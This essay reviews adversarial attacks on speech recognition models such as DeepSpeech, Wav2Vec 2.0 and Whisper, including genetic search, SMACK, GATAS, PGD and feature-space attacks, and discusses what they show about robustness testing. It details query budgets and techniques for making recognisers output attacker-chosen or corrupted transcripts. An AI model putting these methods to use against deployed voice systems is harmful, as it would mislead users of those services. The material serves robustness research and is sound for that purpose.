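A speech model is robust on a recording if no small change to the recording makes the model misrecognize it. A successful attack shows that the model isn't robust on that recording at the noise level used. Failed attacks don't establish robustness, because a five-second clip has 80,000 samples and even 300,000 queries test only a tiny share of the possible changes.

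The genetic attack of Taori and colleagues failed on 65 of 100 recordings, while Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack succeeded on all of the same 100 recordings. The target phrases differed, but both attacks used DeepSpeech, so most of the 65 failures probably came from the limits of the genetic search rather than the model's robustness.

Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, warn that attacks with too many queries "may give a false sense of model robustness due to inefficient query designs". They worked on image classifiers, where an earlier attack called ZOO estimated the gradient one pixel value at a time. AutoZOOM estimates it along random directions instead, and searches over a compressed version of the noise, which a decoder expands to full size. It needed at least 93% fewer queries on average than ZOO, with a similar success rate. If ZOO took 100,000 queries to fool a classifier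 and AutoZOOM took 7,000, a tester who used ZOO with a budget of 10,000 queries would conclude that the classifier was robust, even though AutoZOOM could fool it within that budget.

A successful attack is also weak evidence of how often a model fails in ordinary use. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) added white noise to LibriSpeech recordings at an SNR of 30 dB. This raised the WER of Whisper-tiny, the smallest Whisper model, only from 5.95% to 6.14%. Noise at the same level, but computed from the model's gradients, raised it to 92%. Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied and often noisy audio may explain why random noise had so little effect, but that training did not protect the model from noise optimised to attack it.

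### Why the CTC fitness does not carry over to Whisper

Taori and colleagues calculate fitness from the probability of each character in each frame. Some newer recognisers also output these probabilities, including the CTC versions of Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which learn speech features from unlabelled audio. The same fitness calculation should therefore work on them. Protopopov has also made Wav2Vec 2.0 transcribe an exact target phrase, though with white-box access.

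Whisper has an encoder that processes up to 30 seconds of audio and a decoder that writes the transcript one token at a time. The probability of a target phrase t with K tokens is

P(t | x) = P(t₁ | x) · P(t₂ | t₁, x) · … · P(t_K | t₁ … t_{K−1}, x),

where x is the recording. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, and there are no frame alignments to add up.

Suppose Whisper transcribes a recording as "close the door", the target is "open the door", and each word is one token. The decoder gives "open" a probability of 0.02 as the first word, "the" 0.9 after "open", and "door" 0.8 after "open the". The target phrase has a probability of 0.0144 and a loss of 4.24, of which 3.91 comes from "open". If a mutation raises the probability of "open" to 0.03, the loss falls to 3.84, although the transcript does not change. A genetic algorithm could use this loss as its fitness, just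 as it uses the CTC loss.

An attacker needs the model's score for the target phrase, which is harder to get from an encoder-decoder model than from a CTC model. One query to a CTC model returns enough information to score any phrase. An encoder-decoder model must run its decoder on the particular phrase. For example, if the target phrase contains "open the" but the model would have written "close the", the attacker needs the probability of "the" after "open". A service that returns only the scores of its own transcript gives the probability of "the" after "close" instead.

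Anyone who runs Whisper on their own computer can score any phrase this way, but they also have the weights and can compute gradients. Few attackers who could use a score-only genetic attack on Whisper would therefore have a reason to. This may be why there seem to be no published targeted attacks of that kind on Whisper or other models of its generation, though one may have gone unnoticed.

### Evolving noise against Whisper

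The closest experiment with added noise is Reif and colleagues' untargeted attack, which used only transcripts. In their main tests, they evolved 100 noise patterns for 30 generations on ten recordings, which takes about 30,000 queries. When they penalised only noise with more than half the energy of the speech, the average WER of Wav2Vec 2.0 rose from 7% to about 50%. With a 20% threshold, it reached only 12%. The evolved noise was more harmful than random noise from the same distribution as the starting population, which barely changed the WER.

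The attack caused far fewer errors on the base version of Whisper, and Reif and colleagues conclude that Whisper is more robust. One of their results complicates this conclusion. On average, noise evolved on Wav2Vec 2.0 caused more errors in Whisper than noise evolved on Whisper, although the most harmful pattern came from a search on Whisper. The average search on Whisper therefore missed noise that was more harmful and that another search could find.

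Reif and colleagues attribute this to poor feedback. Small changes to the noise seldom altered Whisper's transcripts, which also varied from run to run. Fitness rose slowly on Whisper but quickly on Wav2Vec 2.0. They suggest the shape of the fitness curve could indicate how vulnerable a model is. But their transfer result suggests a slow rise can also mean the search receives too little information.

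### Changing the speech instead of adding noise

Limits on the loudness of added noise don't cover every change that leaves a sentence intelligible. If a speaker holds one vowel for 20 milliseconds longer, nearly every later sample changes, but people still hear the same sentence. A model that resisted all quiet noise could still fail on this recording.

The attack by Yu, Chang and colleagues, in *SMACK*, searches for changes in prosody, which includes intonation, rhythm and loudness. A generative model rebuilds the recording from its text, the original voice and a list of numbers that controls the prosody. The attack searches for a suitable list in two stages:

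1. A genetic algorithm selects, mixes and mutates lists. It can also insert or delete numbers, because lists may have different lengths. Insertions and deletions become more likely when a candidate's fitness hardly changes, an idea borrowed from momentum mutation, and affect fewer numbers as the search progresses.
2. Once the transcript is close to the target, NES estimates a gradient and adjusts the values without changing the length of the list.

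This two-stage design resembles that of Taori and colleagues, but Yu and colleagues' attack on speech-to-text systems has access only to transcripts. Its fitness function combines the edit distance between two texts with how similar they sound. "Book" is two edits from both "back" and "ok", but it sounds more like "back", so a change in prosody is more likely to make a system confuse those two words. The attack also uses an automatic measure of speech quality to penalise unnatural results.

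SMACK's targeted attacks on two open systems (CMU Sphinx and DeepSpeech 2) and three commercial services had a mean success rate of 84.9% and used about 900 to 1,400 queries each, depending on the system. This shows that genetic search can make a recogniser output the attacker's chosen text without using prediction scores, and with fewer than 1% of Taori and colleagues' 300,000 queries. However, neither open system is a Whisper-type model, and the commercial providers do not generally publish their designs.

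### GATAS on Whisper-tiny

In July 2026, Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, introduced GATAS, which changes individual speech sounds. It uses StyleTTS2, a text-to-speech model that represents each phoneme (a distinct sound of the language) with 512 numbers. GATAS draws random values with a similar mean and spread, then gives each phoneme i a weight κ_i between 0 and 1:

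h′_i = (1 − κ_i) h_i + κ_i r_i,

where h_i is the original representation, r_i the random one and h′_i the mixture. A weight of 0 leaves the phoneme unchanged. The text-to-speech model then turns the mixtures into audio. A sentence with 30 phonemes has only 30 weights to search, while a three-second recording has 48,000 samples.

The genetic algorithm ranked candidates by Pareto dominance, as in Khare and colleagues' work. Its two objectives were the share of the original content words remaining in the transcript and PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues used 100 candidates and up to 100 generations. The search stopped early if at least half of the content words had disappeared and the PESQ score was still at least about 3.5 out of 4.5.

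GATAS was tested on Whisper-tiny with 100 sentences, using only the model's transcripts, and compared with three other attacks. The first, a waveform search, uses the same genetic algorithm but mixes the audio with random noise. The second, SMACK, was designed to make the model output a chosen phrase, so its loss was changed to reward any error. The third, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated gradient steps within a noise limit and requires white-box access.

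| Measure | GATAS | Waveform search | SMACK | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript changed | 98% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Naturalness, automatic score | 4.47 | 2.11 | 2.10 | 4.44 |
| Change in spectrogram | 0.017 | 0.106 | 0.270 | 0.045 |
| Character difference in transcript | 0.047 | 0.695 | 0.191 | 0.157 |
| Difference in transcript's meaning | 0.439 | 0.908 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| Sound quality, listeners (1–5) | 4.81 | 1.24 | 1.31 | 3.73 |
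| Coherence, listeners (1–5) | 3.86 | 1.33 | 1.57 | 3.98 |
| Mean queries | 5,067 | 7,039 | 300 | 200 |
| Mean time | 222 s | 362 s | 224 s | 16 s |

For comparison, listeners gave the unaltered synthetic speech 4.92 for sound quality and 4.01 for coherence.

The success rates barely distinguish the attacks, because any change to the transcript counts as a success. GATAS preserved the audio best but also changed the text least. Its character difference of 0.047 is about two characters in a 40-character sentence. Some of the errors it caused were more serious. For example, "A pound of sugar costs more than eggs" became "A town of Shubber costs more than eggs".

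Wilbrand Peña and colleagues conclude that the choice of what to alter matters more than access to the model's internals. Their comparison with the waveform search supports the claim that this choice matters, since both attacks use the same algorithm and GATAS produced far better audio. But the waveform search had no fixed noise limit, so its poor audio doesn't show how the quieter attacks of Alzantot and colleagues or Taori and colleagues would perform on Whisper. PGD used gradients and altered the waveform, while GATAS used no gradients and altered phonemes, so comparing them can't separate the effect of gradients from the effect of what was altered. A fairer test would use gradients to search the same phoneme weights.

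SMACK's ratings of 1.31 and 1.57 also conflict with Yu and colleagues' own study, in which most of the 168 participants found its audio natural. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues suggest that removing the target phrase made SMACK worse because its search depends on having one. The low ratings are therefore weak evidence about the original attack.

### Do people still hear the original words?

Quiet noise rarely changes what a sentence means to a listener, but changing the phonemes can. If GATAS turns "light" into a sound that people also hear as "night", Whisper is correct to transcribe it as "night". Wilbrand Peña and colleagues asked ten listeners to rate sound quality and coherence, but not to write down the words they heard. A recording can still be coherent after "light" becomes "night", so some of the 98% may not be recognition errors.

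Liao, Zhang and colleagues (June 2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, did ask people to transcribe their altered speech. In their attack, a neural network called WavLM converts a recording into features, the attacker changes these features by up to 10% of their overall size, and a vocoder turns the result back into sound. The attacker uses gradients from Whisper-small, with the loss summed over the correct transcript's tokens, to make that transcript less likely. The attack uses no genetic search and sends no queries to the target.

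The altered recordings raised Whisper-small's WER from 4.75% to 75.43%, but ten volunteers transcribed them with a WER of 5.47%, so most of the errors came from the recogniser. The vocoder caused few of them, since the WER was only 6.6% when Liao and colleagues removed the part of the loss that attacks the recogniser.

Their results also show why testing with added noise can overstate robustness. Under PGD noise on the waveform, the original Whisper-small had a WER of 61%, while a version retrained with one form of adversarial training had a WER of only 9%. The feature attack still gave the retrained model a WER of 71%. Training against noise on individual waveform samples did little to protect it from changes to the speech itself.

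### Do models share the same weaknesses?

If noise made for one recogniser also fools another, the two models probably share a weakness. In Khare and colleagues' test, untargeted recordings evolved against DeepSpeech lost much of their effect on Kaldi, but those evolved against Kaldi transferred better to DeepSpeech. DeepSpeech averaged 3.6 word errors on them, compared with 3.7 or 5.4, depending on the algorithm, on recordings evolved against DeepSpeech itself.

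Khare and colleagues conclude that the systems have both shared and individual weaknesses, but they did not test random noise at the same loudness. DeepSpeech may have been more sensitive to noise in general, which would also explain why more of the effect transferred to it.

Gao and colleagues did include random noise when they tested newer models. Their targets were two sizes of Whisper and three of Speech2Text (S2T), another encoder-decoder recogniser. These are some of their WERs for LibriSpeech at 30 dB, in percent:

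| Added noise | Whisper-tiny | Whisper-base | S2T-small | S2T-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.95 | 4.45 | 3.72 | 3.08 |
| White noise | 6.14 | 4.49 | 3.72 | 3.07 |
| PGD on Whisper-tiny | 92.34 | 43.77 | 21.01 | 13.59 |
| PGD on S2T-small | 12.56 | 8.82 | 100.00 | 17.14 |
| PGD on S2T-large | 18.11 | 14.21 | 49.65 | 100.00 |

All the transferred noise did more harm than white noise, so the models share some weaknesses. The effect was usually much stronger within a family of models than between families, and strongest on the model that supplied the gradients.

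Attacks developed on other models can fail almost completely when transferred to Whisper. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), a study of attacks that use a language model to forecast what a speaker will say, four methods built on CTC surrogates left Whisper-small's word error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal value of roughly 4%. This may be because Whisper's encoder uses the whole 30-second window, so clean audio on either side of a three-second altered passage can help it recover the words.

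The failed transfer shows only that those methods did not find noise that works on both kinds of model. It does not show that Whisper-small is robust, because Liao and colleagues' PGD attack, which had access to the gradients, reached a WER of 61% on the same model.

Changes to speech features seem to transfer better. Liao and colleagues' recordings, made using only Whisper-small, produced WERs of 52.96% on Whisper-large, 42.12% on Wav2Vec2 and 39.80% on HuBERT, on average 26.6 points higher than the strongest earlier attack they tested. They argue that noise on individual samples fits the details of one model, while the features describe sounds that every recogniser has to distinguish. The results fit this explanation, but they cover transfer from Whisper to CTC models, while the failed attempts went in the opposite direction.

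### Genetic search as a testing tool

A developer who has the model's weights should normally start with a gradient-based attack such as PGD. In the GATAS experiment, PGD took 16 seconds per sentence and GATAS took 222. For 1,000 test sentences, that is about 4 hours for PGD and 62 for GATAS.

Genetic search is more useful when the developer cares about something that has no gradient, such as the number of content words that survive in a transcript. A developer could also test a complete voice assistant, including the software that acts on the transcript, and use the severity of its mistakes as the fitness score. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues leave such tests to future work. An outside auditor who can only submit recordings may be unable to compute gradients.

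A genetic search can also reveal a faulty white-box test. An attacker with gradients has more information, so if a gradient attack fails but a genetic search succeeds within the same noise limit, the developer should suspect that the gradient attack was faulty.

A developer should count a recording as resistant only if every attack tried on it has failed, and should report the noise limit, the number of queries and what the attacker could see. A tester can also start the search from noise that worked on another model, which might have helped Reif and colleagues in their search on Whisper.
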